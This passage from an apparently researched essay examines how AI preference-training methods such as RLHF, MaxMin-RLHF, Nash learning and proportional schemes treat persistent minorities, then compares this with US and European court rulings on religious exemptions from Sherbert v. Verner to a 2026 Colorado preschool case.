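Pooling also hides whether there is a minority. A would win the same 80 percent of comparisons if all 100 raters preferred it but each carelessly picked B one time in five. To tell the two cases apart, the developer could ask each rater two such questions and record who answered what. About 20 percent of raters will choose the blunt answer both times if 20 people really want blunt answers, but only 4 percent will if everyone is merely careless. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater cannot separate such populations, while two are enough to recover the mix of opinions under fairly mild conditions. A developer can therefore check whether the same people keep losing by asking each rater just one more question.

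### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write about films using made-up preference data, in which 80 percent of raters liked positive text and 20 percent liked short text. The trained model wrote positive but long text, which satisfied only the majority. Text can be both positive and short, so the model could have satisfied the minority too without making its text less positive.

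They then used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes, and varied the sizes of the groups. For each mixture, they fitted one reward model and checked how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

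When majority raters outnumbered minority raters two to one, the reward model already predicted the minority's preferences no better than chance (50 percent), and at ten to one it did clearly worse.

The proposed fix first sorts the raters into two groups. The algorithm starts with two reward models, assigns each rater to whichever model better predicts her choices, refits each model to its new group, and repeats. After four rounds, it had sorted every simulated rater correctly. Each step of the chatbot's training then focuses on whichever group is currently doing worse.

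In three tests, the simulated minority preferred the repaired chatbot's answers to the original model's between 56 and 60 percent of the time. With ordinary training on the ten-to-one mixture, the figure was only 45 or 46 percent, so that training left the minority worse off than no training. The majority's figures stayed within about a point of its best results from ordinary training. Each test used only 50 instructions, so a gap of a point or two means little, but the minority's gain was much larger.

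These raters were easy to sort into groups because a language model played two assigned roles, and the researchers told the algorithm that there were two groups. Real people's preferences are messier. The models were also small by today's standards, but a larger model alone would not solve the problem, which comes from fitting one score to conflicting choices.

MaxMin-RLHF aims to give the worst-off group the best result a single model can, however much everyone else loses. Suppose one way of answering gives each of 80 people a benefit of 10 and each of 20 others a benefit of 4, while another gives all 100 a benefit of 5. The method picks the second, taking 5 from each of the 80 to give 1 more to each of the 20. It would do the same if the smaller group had only two people. It also has to compare benefits across groups, so it needs the same common scale of feeling that was a problem in the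 thought experiment about Bob.

### Strong preferences that comparisons miss

A comparison shows which answer a person prefers but little about how much she cares. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting damage as "distortion". They divide the average benefit of the best possible policy by that of the policy a training method produces, and take the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people could have been twice as well off on average.

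Let every benefit lie between 0 and 1, and let β measure how reliably people's choices follow their preferences. If β is 5, someone who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99 percent of the time, but someone who gets 0.1 and 0 picks the better one only 62 percent of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of people get 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.1 from each of the ordinary answers and nothing from the special one. In a contest with any ordinary answer, the special one wins

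0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50

of the time. It looks like a tie, yet the special answer has an average benefit of 0.20 and the ordinary ones have 0.08. If there are many ordinary answers and each rater makes a single comparison, no method can reliably pick out the one that a fifth of people badly want. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that every method has a distortion of at least

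(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which comes to about 2.5 when β is 5.

Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, does no worse than that. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote, without scoring the answers. Ordinary RLHF can do about twice as badly when β is large. When the developer also requires the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour, as developers normally do, RLHF's worst case gets exponentially worse as β increases.

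The guarantee for Nash learning covers the average person, so a minority can't rely on it. In the example of the worried patients, the reassuring answer beats the blunt one by 80 votes to 20, so Nash learning would always give the reassuring one, even to the 20 who prefer the blunt one.

Pooling can also hurt the majority. Suppose 97 percent of people get 1 from answer c, 0.2 from a and nothing from b, while the other 3 percent like only b. If the developer has raters nearly always compare a and b with c rather than with each other, both lose almost every time. But with β at 5, b wins 3.6 percent of its comparisons and a wins 3.2 percent, so this choice of comparisons leads the reward model to score b higher. If the original chatbot hardly ever gave answer c and the developer limits how far it may change, training will make it favour b over a, even though a would do people more than six times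 as much good on average. Gölz and colleagues base their exponential result on a case like this one.

### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each group's favourite answer a chance of being selected in proportion to the group's size. The developer sees only pooled comparisons, so the method has to estimate the sizes. Anyone whose favourite is answer A will choose A in every comparison, so the share of people whose favourite is A can't be larger than the share who choose it in its worst comparison. The method calculates this upper limit for every answer and sets the chances in proportion to the limits.

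In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. In their worst contests, A gets 60 percent, B gets 40 percent and C gets nothing. The chatbot would therefore answer with A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time. Borda scoring would always choose B, and counting majority verdicts would always choose A.

The estimates are exact in that example but can be imprecise when there are many answers. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pooled comparisons can always guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional chance, where M is the number of answers. With 20 answers, the limit is a tenth of that chance. They also prove that no method can guarantee groups any fixed fraction of their proportional chance and still always choose an answer that beats every rival head to head. Their algorithm has a parameter that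 developers can adjust to favor one aim or the other.

How much proportionality reduces overall preference for the recommendations depends a great deal on the data. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF recommended films that people preferred to a randomly chosen one 78 percent of the time, but at least one group's favourite had no chance of appearing. With the method set to full proportionality, the figure fell to 60 percent, but even the worst-served group got about half its proportional chance. Groups also had much less to gain from lying about their preferences under the proportional method.

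The trade-off was even worse for a small language model trained on made-up colour preferences. Its win rate against the untrained model was 62 percent, compared with 86 percent for a standard method, and the worst-served group got only 9 percent of its share. On a more realistic set of instructions, where groups differed in the style of answer they wanted, the win rate fell by less than one point and the worst-served group's share rose from 38 to 50 percent. GPT-4.1 did the rating in that experiment, and Kim and colleagues warn that its errors make the results less clear.

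Applying each method to the 80 people who want reassurance and the 20 who want bluntness gives a rough comparison. It assumes that everyone gains equally from getting the answer they prefer and that there is no limit on how much the chatbot can change.

| Method | How often the 80 get their preferred answer | How often the 20 do | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, pushed hard | almost always | almost never | about 80% |
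| Nash learning | always | never | 80% |
| Training for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional chances | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Each user picks a style | always | always | 100% |

Proportional chances are a surprisingly wasteful way to help the twenty, because the chatbot gives blunt answers to a random fifth of everybody, including frightened people who wanted comfort. A draw might be a fair way to settle something that has to be the same for everyone, especially if it is repeated often, as with proportionality over many votes. But the tone of a private conversation can differ from person to person, so setting it by a draw needlessly gives some people answers they don't want.

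### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers can also change how they process ratings before training. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers on qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed about 85 percent of the time. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained models on the same toxicity ratings, processed in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than replacing each answer's ratings with the majority rating.

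The gain may come partly from having more ratings to learn from, since a majority vote turns about three ratings into one, so the experiment doesn't establish that listening to minorities makes a model better for everyone. It also doesn't show whether the outvoted raters liked the new models any better, because another language model scored the results for toxicity.

*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a way to preserve people's disagreement in the finished system. The developer fits a small collection of reward models that disagree as often as people do. If 20 percent of raters prefer the blunt answer, about 20 percent of the reward models must score it higher too. The developer doesn't need to know who the raters are or sort them into groups. Each reward model is then used to train its own version of the chatbot, and the system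 can pick a version at random or show the user several answers. Showing both answers would solve the patients' problem with only a little more reading, but it would not help decide who gets a hospital bed.

### Personalisation as an opt-out

When each user picks a style, as in the last row of the comparison above, dissenters can opt out of the majority's taste. Nobody has to judge whether they are sincere, and the majority keeps what it had. Users can change a setting or write an instruction. The system can also infer what a user wants. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a person's preferences from a handful of choices by treating her as a blend of a few common types.

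Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, offer a guarantee for personalisation by group. The developer lists the groups in advance, and the system recognises a user's groups from context such as her settings and saved memories. Groups overlap, so a user may be young, rural and religious but can get only one answer. Treating every combination as a separate group would mean up to 1,024 training problems for ten groups. Their algorithm instead learns a single policy. With enough data, no listed group would, on average, much prefer any fixed mixture of answers to what its members get.

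The researchers tested the new method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Under Nash learning, the best fixed mixture for the worst-served group would have given its members 28 percent more benefit than they got. Under the new method, that gap was 8 percent, and every group the researchers checked did better.

Protecting small groups takes more data because the number of ratings required is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. Protecting a community that makes up 3 percent of users takes about twenty times as many ratings as protecting one that makes up 60 percent. The guarantee also depends on how much a group's members agree. It becomes nearly perfect when they share a favourite answer, but if membership doesn't predict what people want, it is no better than the general limit that Gölz and colleagues found. Demographic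 labels may be a poor way to define groups. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement about toxicity among raters of the same gender, political leaning or ethnicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

A guarantee to a group can fail individual members. The nineteen-year-old in the religious community wants the AI to look at a lump, but if the system has inferred her community from her messages, it may answer as most of the community would like and steer her toward a human doctor. It would then have opted her out based on a guess about her beliefs. Personalisation works as an opt-out only if she can see what the system has assumed about her and overrule it.

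Developers also limit how far personalisation goes. Users cannot change OpenAI's hard rules, for example. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can fix further settings, so an employee may be unable to change how her firm's assistant behaves. Halpern and colleagues report calls for another limit, because a chatbot that adapts to each user may narrow what she hears and reinforce what she already believes. This limit is harder to defend than a ban on helping with weapons, because a company that overrules a user is substituting its own view of what she should hear. But a user who asks never to hear a fact that favours her opponents is choosing more than a style, such as blunt answers. She is choosing to be misinformed, and her vote affects other people. It seems reasonable to let her choose the tone and emphasis while still correcting her if she gets the facts wrong.

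### Statements and rules for everyone

Some decisions have to produce a single text, such as a public statement or a model's basic rules. Several projects have used AI to draft texts that people on both sides can accept.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach legitimate agreement by freely exchanging reasons. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 participants. The members of a small group first wrote their opinions on a social or political question. One language model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule and showed the group the winning statement. The members then wrote critiques, which the system used to draft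 and choose a revised statement.

A dissenter has the best chance to change the text when she critiques it. Her first opinion is one of several, and she writes it without knowing what the others think. By the second round, she can point to the sentence she cannot accept. When the researchers compared the texts numerically, they found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

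Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at about 56 percent. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after simply sharing opinions.

It is hard to know whether less division means that members of a lasting minority have heard a good argument or have grown tired of disagreeing. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the website LessWrong, says the researchers measured consensus and the fairness of the process because they saw common ground as a step toward collective action. Someone who expects to lose may care more about having her objection on record. The statements were also not binding. If the imaginary region used the machine to write its health policy, the policy might describe the beliefs of the 3,000 respectfully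 and still give them the same AI doctors.

The difficulty grows with the number of people. A small group can check whether a statement is fair to each member, but nobody can read 100,000 opinions, so an AI has to summarise them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI in large public deliberations, but concede that language models often under-represent minority views in summaries, citing work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) among others. Even in a perfectly proportional 500-word summary, a community with 3 percent of the population would get 15 words, which is enough to say that it objects but hardly enough to say why. A better rule might give each distinct argument the space it needs, however few people make it.

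Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project left out rules that divided its participants. Under its scoring, even a rule that everyone in one of the two opinion groups supported needed the support of 72.3 percent of the other group. A rule with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent of each. A small group could therefore block a rule as easily as a large one.

This gives the smaller group strong protection against rules it hates, but the larger group loses the chance to impose them. If the two groups disagree about whether a chatbot should favour the common good over individual liberty, and neither rule is adopted, the chatbot still has to respond when a user asks about compulsory vaccination. Its answer will depend on its original training data and on how the developer interprets the remaining rules. A group that liked these default answers would benefit from blocking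 every proposed rule.

The project produced a working model that showed less social bias on standard tests than a comparison model trained on rules written by Anthropic, and was about as good at language and mathematics. These tests measured the model's overall quality, not whether people whose proposals failed were any happier with it.

In OpenAI's collective alignment project, participants had less power. The company decided which changes to make to its Model Spec, and did not adopt all those that the participants' rankings suggested. This kind of consultation can uncover a rule that almost everybody dislikes, but it gives a minority that disagrees with both the public and the company no way to insist on anything. For such people, the freedom to change a default afterwards is probably worth more than being one of a thousand people who helped to set it.

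### A limit on how much anyone can lose

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people could decline a collective decision made by an AI and get an alternative, although some laws already let people refuse certain automated decisions. We therefore have no figures on how many people would leave, or how much their leaving would harm those who stayed.

The nearest design guarantees that no one will lose more than a set amount. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare a person's welfare under a model with what she would get if the model chose between its options at random. They then look for the model with the highest average welfare that keeps everybody above a floor. The floor might be zero, so that no one does worse than under random choice, or it might let each person lose up to a fixed fraction of the most she could have gained. The calculation gives extra weight to anyone who would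 otherwise fall below the floor and leaves everyone else's weight unchanged.

They tested this on choices that 2,387 people made between chatbot answers. Under ordinary RLHF, some of these people were worse off than they would have been with random answers. This also happened with a model that maximised average welfare and with one that imitated a random dictator. The floor removed these cases but lowered average welfare, and a higher floor lowered it more.

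This kind of floor suits persistent minorities unusually well because it applies to a person's total across all the questions. People who lose occasionally usually stay above it, so only those who lose repeatedly or very badly get extra weight. Unlike personalisation, a floor can also work for outcomes that everyone has to share. In the same study, people disagreed about which way the decision should go when choosing between car accidents or between chatbot answers. On kidney allocation and food donations, they mostly agreed on the direction but differed in how strongly they felt. A floor would be most useful for the car decisions, because chatbots can give users different answers but everyone on the road has to live with the same cars.

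The protection can leave everyone else much worse off. If 999 people want yes on a single yes-or-no question, one wants no, and the floor is set at zero, the system must choose no half the time. The average share of people who get their way then falls from 99.9 percent to 50. With many questions, the system can compensate the dissenter on matters the others care less about, so they lose much less. Even so, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that nearly all the loss from the floor came from a small number of people, and that including them left everyone else considerably worse off.

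The paper also describes two ways to limit that loss. Under the first, people must accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough. At a moderately high setting, for instance, a person might have to accept a loss of three units for every unit that people gain on average. The second caps the loss that including any one person may cause to the rest, and reduces her influence if she exceeds the cap. The same stubborn dissenter could therefore gain influence under the floor and lose it under the cap, depending on whether the designer sees her as harmed by the others or as harming them.

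The researchers in this study inferred who would be harmed from stored choices, without asking people whether they objected. They assumed that each person's preferences are a simple weighted sum of an answer's features. Anyone whose objection did not fit those features would get no protection and have no way to register the objection. Asking people whether they object would fix that, but some would falsely claim to object because they could gain an exemption without giving anything up.

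## Court cases on who qualifies for an exemption

Judges have spent decades deciding which objectors to excuse from a rule, and they have to justify each decision in writing to the losing side. Their cases help show which arguments for exemptions hold up, because the objectors are real people and the opposing lawyers look hard for weaknesses.

Court cases are much worse evidence of how often exemptions work. Most disputes never reach a court, and the US Supreme Court hears only a few of those that do. Adam Feldman, writing for the advocacy group First Liberty, reports that religious claimants have won there at a remarkably high rate for nearly two decades. That rate reflects the justices and the cases they choose. It doesn't show whether the exemptions later did any harm, and judges rarely go back to check.

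Most of the cases below concern the Free Exercise Clause of the US Constitution's First Amendment, which bars governments from prohibiting the free exercise of religion. The clause doesn't bind private companies, so a company that sold a chatbot wouldn't have to obey it, but an American region that ran its health service with AI would.

### Four questions

When US judges review a refusal most strictly, they ask four questions in order:

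1. Does the objector sincerely hold a religious belief? Judges may ask whether she really believes something, but not whether it is true.
2. Does the rule put a substantial burden on her when she acts on that belief?
3. Does the government have a compelling interest, meaning one of the highest importance, in applying the rule to her?
4. Could it serve that interest in a less restrictive way?

The objector must prove the first two points. The government must then prove that its interest is compelling and that no less restrictive method would serve it, a standard lawyers call strict scrutiny.

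### A textile worker's Saturdays

*Sherbert v. Verner* (1963) was the first religious case in which the Supreme Court required the government to show a compelling interest. According to the Pew Research Center, the Court had previously required this only in cases about free speech and racial discrimination.

Adell Sherbert worked in a South Carolina textile mill. In 1957 she joined the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which keeps the Sabbath on Saturday. The mill let her work a five-day week at the time, but two years later it put every shift on a six-day week. She refused to work on Saturdays, the mill fired her, and three other mills had no five-day work to offer. The state then denied her unemployment benefits, ruling that she had turned down suitable work without good cause.

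In Sherbert v. Verner, nobody doubted that Adell Sherbert's religious beliefs were sincere. The state courts found that denying her unemployment benefits did not burden her religion, since she remained free to keep her Sabbath. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that forcing her to choose between her religion and her benefits was like fining her for Saturday worship. It added that South Carolina law already spared workers who objected to working on Sundays from a similar choice.

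The state was mainly concerned that people might fake a religious objection to Saturday work, which would drain the benefit fund and make it harder for employers to fill Saturday shifts. The Court found no proof that anyone had done this. Even with proof, it said, the state would have had to show that it couldn't stop the fraud in some other way. There were also few honest claims, since all but two of the at least 150 Adventists in the area had found work that left Saturdays free.

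Two years earlier, in *Braunfeld v. Brown*, the Court had refused to exempt Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers from a Sunday closing law. The justices in *Sherbert* explained that the state had wanted one day of rest for everybody, and that exemptions would have been hard to administer or given the exempt shops a large advantage over their competitors. Justice Potter Stewart thought the two decisions contradicted each other, because a shopkeeper who had to close on both Saturday and Sunday might lose his business, whereas Sherbert stood to lose at most 22 weeks of benefits. He was right that the shopkeepers' burden was heavier, but a shop that opens on Sunday can take trade from rivals who have to stay closed, while Sherbert's benefits took no customers from anyone.

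Justice John Marshall Harlan had a better objection in his dissent. South Carolina had treated Sherbert like anyone else who couldn't work for personal reasons. It had also refused benefits to a mother who could no longer work the third shift because she had four children to look after. After *Sherbert*, the state had to pay Sherbert but could still refuse the mother. The majority had no good answer to this, except that the Constitution mentions religion but not childcare. Brian Leiter made much the same complaint fifty years later.

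### The Amish and the ninth grade

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers withdrew their children, aged 14 and 15, after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each man $5. Wisconsin's supreme court overturned the convictions, and in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the US Supreme Court upheld that decision.

The state conceded that the men were sincere in their beliefs. High school would clearly burden their religious practice by taking Amish teenagers away from farm and church at the age when they learn to be Amish adults. One expert testified that compulsory attendance could eventually destroy the Amish community in the United States.

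Wisconsin replied that people need education to vote sensibly and support themselves. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed, but thought one or two more years of school would add very little for these children, who had finished eight grades and were learning to farm. None of the county's Amish were out of work or known to have taken public assistance.

Burger was asking about P in Patten's account of exemptions, the benefit of one more person following the rule. Cases often depend on how broadly judges describe this benefit. Wisconsin's interest was enormous if described as educating the young, but almost any serious burden would outweigh it if described as giving a few farm children two more years of school. The narrow description is more accurate about the objector's case, but a rule that can survive any single exemption can still collapse after ten thousand, so judges should count everyone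 likely to claim an exemption on the same ground. That would hardly have changed the result here, since a 1968 survey had found only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin.

Wisconsin also had a less restrictive option. Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer suggested copying Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week, worked at home under their parents' supervision and kept a journal. Wisconsin's school superintendent rejected this plan because it wasn't "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling. The plan was a substitute burden, like one a hospital might ask objecting nurses to take on, and Wisconsin could hardly call it unworkable when other states were already using it.

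Burger then made the exemption very hard for others to get. He relied on the Amish community's three centuries of history and its members' reputation for hard work and obeying the law, and remarked that few other groups could make such a strong case. He also excluded objections that were "philosophical and personal rather than religious", like those that led Henry David Thoreau to withdraw from society to Walden Pond. Under this approach, the community of 3,000 that rejects AI medicine would struggle to qualify because it can't show centuries of refusing something so new. The atheist nurse who shares its view would not qualify because the nurse's objection isn't religious.

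Justice William O. Douglas objected to both restrictions. He wrote that a religion is a religion whatever its members' criminal records, and that the Court had already accepted deep moral convictions as grounds for refusing to fight in wars. An AI developer has even less reason to follow Burger, because no constitution requires it to favour religion over other convictions.

### The children nobody asked

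Douglas's more serious complaint was that exempting the parents imposed their religion on their children, and only one of the three children had testified. Frieda Yoder, who was 15, said she had left school because of her own religious beliefs, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. He wanted the other two cases sent back to Wisconsin so that a judge could ask Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy what they wanted.

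The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed that they were keeping their children out of school against the children's wishes. The majority left open what should happen if a child wanted to go. Burger also worried that a state which "saved" children by keeping them in high school would largely decide their religious future. This is a fair point, though taking them out may also decide their religious future.

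Wisconsin argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. Burger called this highly speculative and saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members. Yet Justice Byron White, who voted with him, cited testimony from an expert Burger relied on that many had left. Douglas cited a loss of 30 percent in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 percent elsewhere. White thought the case was close. He wrote that some of these children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, but he wasn't convinced that those who left school after the eighth grade would be unable to catch up later.

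Burger was wrong to treat the leavers as hypothetical, given losses on that scale in some districts. An AI school or health service could at least ask every child in private each year what they want. But asking would not be enough, because a 14-year-old who has never seen a high school doesn't know much about what she is refusing, and she may suspect that her parents will find out what she said. She would be better protected if she could also change her mind at 17 without having lost too much.

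### The fear of anarchy

Alfred Smith and Galen Black were counsellors at a private drug rehabilitation clinic in Oregon. The clinic fired them for taking peyote at ceremonies of the Native American Church, and Oregon refused them unemployment benefits. The case resembled *Sherbert*, except that peyote was illegal in Oregon.

In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled for Oregon and largely abandoned the four questions. The government now needs no compelling reason to refuse an exemption from a law that is neutral towards religion and generally applicable, meaning that it covers everyone alike. Justice Antonin Scalia, quoting a nineteenth-century polygamy case, wrote that otherwise each person could "become a law unto himself". He expected people to ask for exemptions from taxes, military service, vaccination and child neglect laws.

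Scalia wrote, in a sentence quoted by the National Constitution Center, that the Court had "never held" that religious belief excuses breaking an otherwise valid law. *Yoder* seems to be such a holding. According to the Pew Research Center's summary, Scalia explained it as a "hybrid" because the Amish had relied on parents' rights as well as religious freedom. He said *Sherbert* did not apply because unemployment offices already looked at each person's reasons for refusing work. The hybrid theory is not very convincing, since Burger had written in *Yoder* that even a uniform rule can violate the Constitution if it burdens religion too heavily.

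Still, Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Harry Blackmun gave Scalia some unintended support. Both wanted to keep the old test and applied it to the same facts. O'Connor would have refused the exemption because she thought Oregon had to enforce its drug law uniformly to protect people's health. Blackmun would have granted it. He asked what Oregon gained by banning religious use in particular, and noted that the state had not prosecuted either man, that the Church supervised its ceremonies closely and that there was practically no illegal trade in peyote. If two judges can use one test to reach opposite results, people can't easily predict which laws they will have to obey.

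Scalia preferred to leave exemptions to legislatures, and noted that Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico had already exempted religious peyote use. He admitted that less popular religions would do worse under this approach. This is a serious drawback for a persistent minority, because the group must ask for an exemption from the people who keep outvoting it.

This time the legislature did help the objectors. Large churches, which had also lost protection under *Smith*, joined small ones in lobbying Congress, which passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act in 1993. As quoted in Teaching American History's *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith*, the Act allows the government to burden someone's religious exercise only if applying the burden "to the person" furthers a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Because of the phrase "to the person", officials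 have to justify refusing the particular objector as well as having the rule, which is closer to Blackmun's way of putting the question than to O'Connor's.

The Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress could not impose the Religious Freedom Restoration Act on the states. The Act still binds the federal government, and many states have passed their own versions. The strength of a person's claim can therefore depend on which level of government made the rule they object to.

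### Rules that already have exceptions

*Smith* protects only generally applicable rules, so lawyers now argue about which rules qualify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025), a rule is not generally applicable if officials can grant exemptions case by case, or if it treats religious and secular conduct differently. The government must then show that the rule passes strict scrutiny.

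In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), a Catholic foster care agency would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents, and the city stopped referring children to it. The city's standard contract let an official grant exceptions to its non-discrimination rule. The Court ruled for the agency because the official had this power, even though no official had ever used it.

Two good reasons support this approach. A government that excuses some people has shown it can tolerate some non-compliance, so it can't easily claim that everyone must obey. If it grants secular exemptions but refuses religious ones that would do no more harm, it also seems to be ranking secular reasons above religious ones.

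The first reason is weaker when exceptions add up. Suppose the imaginary region keeps a register of infections that works as long as no more than 5,000 of its 100,000 residents are missing. It has already left out 4,000 seasonal workers because their records are a nuisance to collect. The register works without them, but that doesn't mean a second exception would be harmless. If the region also excused the 3,000 religious objectors, 7,000 people would be missing and the register would fail. The region could make room for the objectors by collecting the records of 2,000 of the workers. If it won't, it ought to explain why it would rather save itself the trouble than respect the objectors' conscience.

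The approach also gives rule-makers a reason to write harsher rules. A city attorney who has read *Fulton* might well advise removing every exception from a contract, including those for hardship, so that no one can cite them later to claim an exemption.

### Eweida and the freedom to resign

European judges weigh the same considerations less mechanically, asking whether a restriction on religion is proportionate to its aim and usually leaving national authorities some room to decide. The leading case on religion at work is *Eweida and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled on four Christians' claims together.

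Nadia Eweida worked at a British Airways check-in desk and wanted to wear a small cross where passengers could see it. The uniform rules forbade this, although the airline let other staff wear turbans and headscarves. She spent several months at home without pay before the airline changed the rules. Shirley Chaplin, a nurse, also wanted to wear a cross, but her hospital feared that a patient might pull on the chain or that the cross might touch an open wound.

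Eweida won and Chaplin lost, although their beliefs were much the same, because their employers had different reasons for their rules. The airline wanted to protect its corporate image, but it had already allowed exceptions and later changed its policy, which suggested that a discreet cross did that image no harm. The hospital wanted to protect patients, and the judges thought its managers understood the risks better than a court could. The other two applicants, who had refused some services to same-sex couples, also lost.

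Three parts of the ruling bear on AI systems more directly than the American cases do. British Airways was a private company, and the court held the United Kingdom responsible because its law had failed to protect Eweida from her employer. A government could in principle owe the same protection to someone who depends on a company's AI. The judges also didn't require her to prove that Christianity commands its followers to wear a cross, although her claim had failed in Britain partly because she couldn't show that the rule disadvantaged Christians as a group. Finally, they weighed her freedom to resign along with other considerations instead of treating it as enough to defeat her claim. That seems a sensible way to treat a user's freedom to switch to another chatbot.

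### Opting out of storybooks

Recent American cases have moved back towards the objectors. In 2022, the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons. One of them, *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, is about a girl whose uncle marries a man. The board at first let parents withdraw their children when teachers used the books. It ended these opt-outs in 2023, saying there were too many requests to handle without disrupting classes and that children might feel stigmatised when classmates left. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued.

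The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the parents in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). As the Congressional Research Service explains, Justice Samuel Alito held that the books and the ban on opt-outs together threatened to undermine the beliefs the parents wanted to pass on. He compared this burden to the one in *Yoder* and applied strict scrutiny without asking whether the rule was generally applicable. He wrote that, until a final decision, the board should be told to warn these parents before a teacher used the books and to let them withdraw their children.

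Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that nobody had forced the parents to do anything against their religion. Wisconsin had ordered Amish parents to do something their faith forbade, while Montgomery County had only exposed children to ideas their parents disliked. If exposure was enough, parents might object to a teacher's wedding photo or a pupil's family tree. The Conversation's *In LGBTQ+ storybook case, Supreme Court handed a win to parental rights* reports that she predicted "impossible administrative burdens" for schools that had to give notice of every lesson that might offend someone. Education Week (2025) reports that education groups also warned that parents might go on to reject lessons on critical thinking, drug abuse or Earth Day.

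Alito replied that the board already ran several opt-outs, including one for sex education, so it could not call another one unworkable. This is the argument from existing exceptions again, and it is weaker here than he thought. Sex education is usually taught in separate lessons that a school can announce in advance, whereas a teacher might pick up a storybook on any morning. Justice Clarence Thomas addressed that difficulty more directly. Howe's *Court allows parents to opt their children out of school lessons* reports that he blamed the board for weaving the books into everyday teaching when it could have taught them separately. Otherwise, he argued, schools could avoid any opt-out by spreading the disputed material across their lessons.

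There is still little evidence on the workload. After the ruling, the board promised to study the decision and plan next steps consistent with both the decision and its own values. It didn't say how many families were asking for opt-outs or how much staff time the requests took, the figures that would show whether Sotomayor was right. The ruling has already had one effect that few people on either side had in mind. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least one court has cited *Mahmoud* in a case about a state law that put the Ten Commandments in classrooms, to support the view that such a display is coercive.

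An AI tutor could give one child a different story without anyone leaving the room or the other children knowing. That would remove most of the disruption and much of the stigma. But it would not address Sotomayor's other concern, that public schools exist partly so that children can learn to live with people unlike themselves.

### Colorado's preschools

The Court now has to decide how many exceptions a rule can have before it stops being generally applicable. Colorado pays for children to attend preschools that their parents choose, on condition that the preschools don't discriminate. Religion Clause (2026), a law blog, reports that the state excluded Catholic preschools because they insist on considering the sexual orientation and gender identity of children and parents when deciding whom to admit. The appeals court ruled in Colorado's favor in September 2025, according to the docket of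 *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*.

The preschools asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Smith*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith* (2026) notes that the justices declined to consider that question. They agreed to consider the narrower questions of which exceptions count under *Smith* and how *Smith* fits with earlier rulings on public funding for religious schools. Lower courts disagree about the exceptions. According to the parish's account, summarised in The Daily Signal's *Can Colorado Exclude Catholics From ‘Universal’ Preschool Program?*, some courts count any exception that undermines the government's aim to a similar degree, while others count little besides unlimited official discretion.

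The Court heard the case on 3 November 2026. Whitehurst and Kunzelman (2026) set out the two sides in *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program*. The Catholic preschools say that Colorado lets other preschools give priority to disabled children or those from poor families, so it should allow religious admissions rules too. They also say that their enrolment has fallen by 20 percent since the programme began, and that including them would not take any places from the more than 2,000 preschools already in it. Colorado answers that the other priorities are consistent with its anti-discrimination rules. Its lawyer added that preschools are not interchangeable, and that a family suffers when the one that suits its life turns it away.

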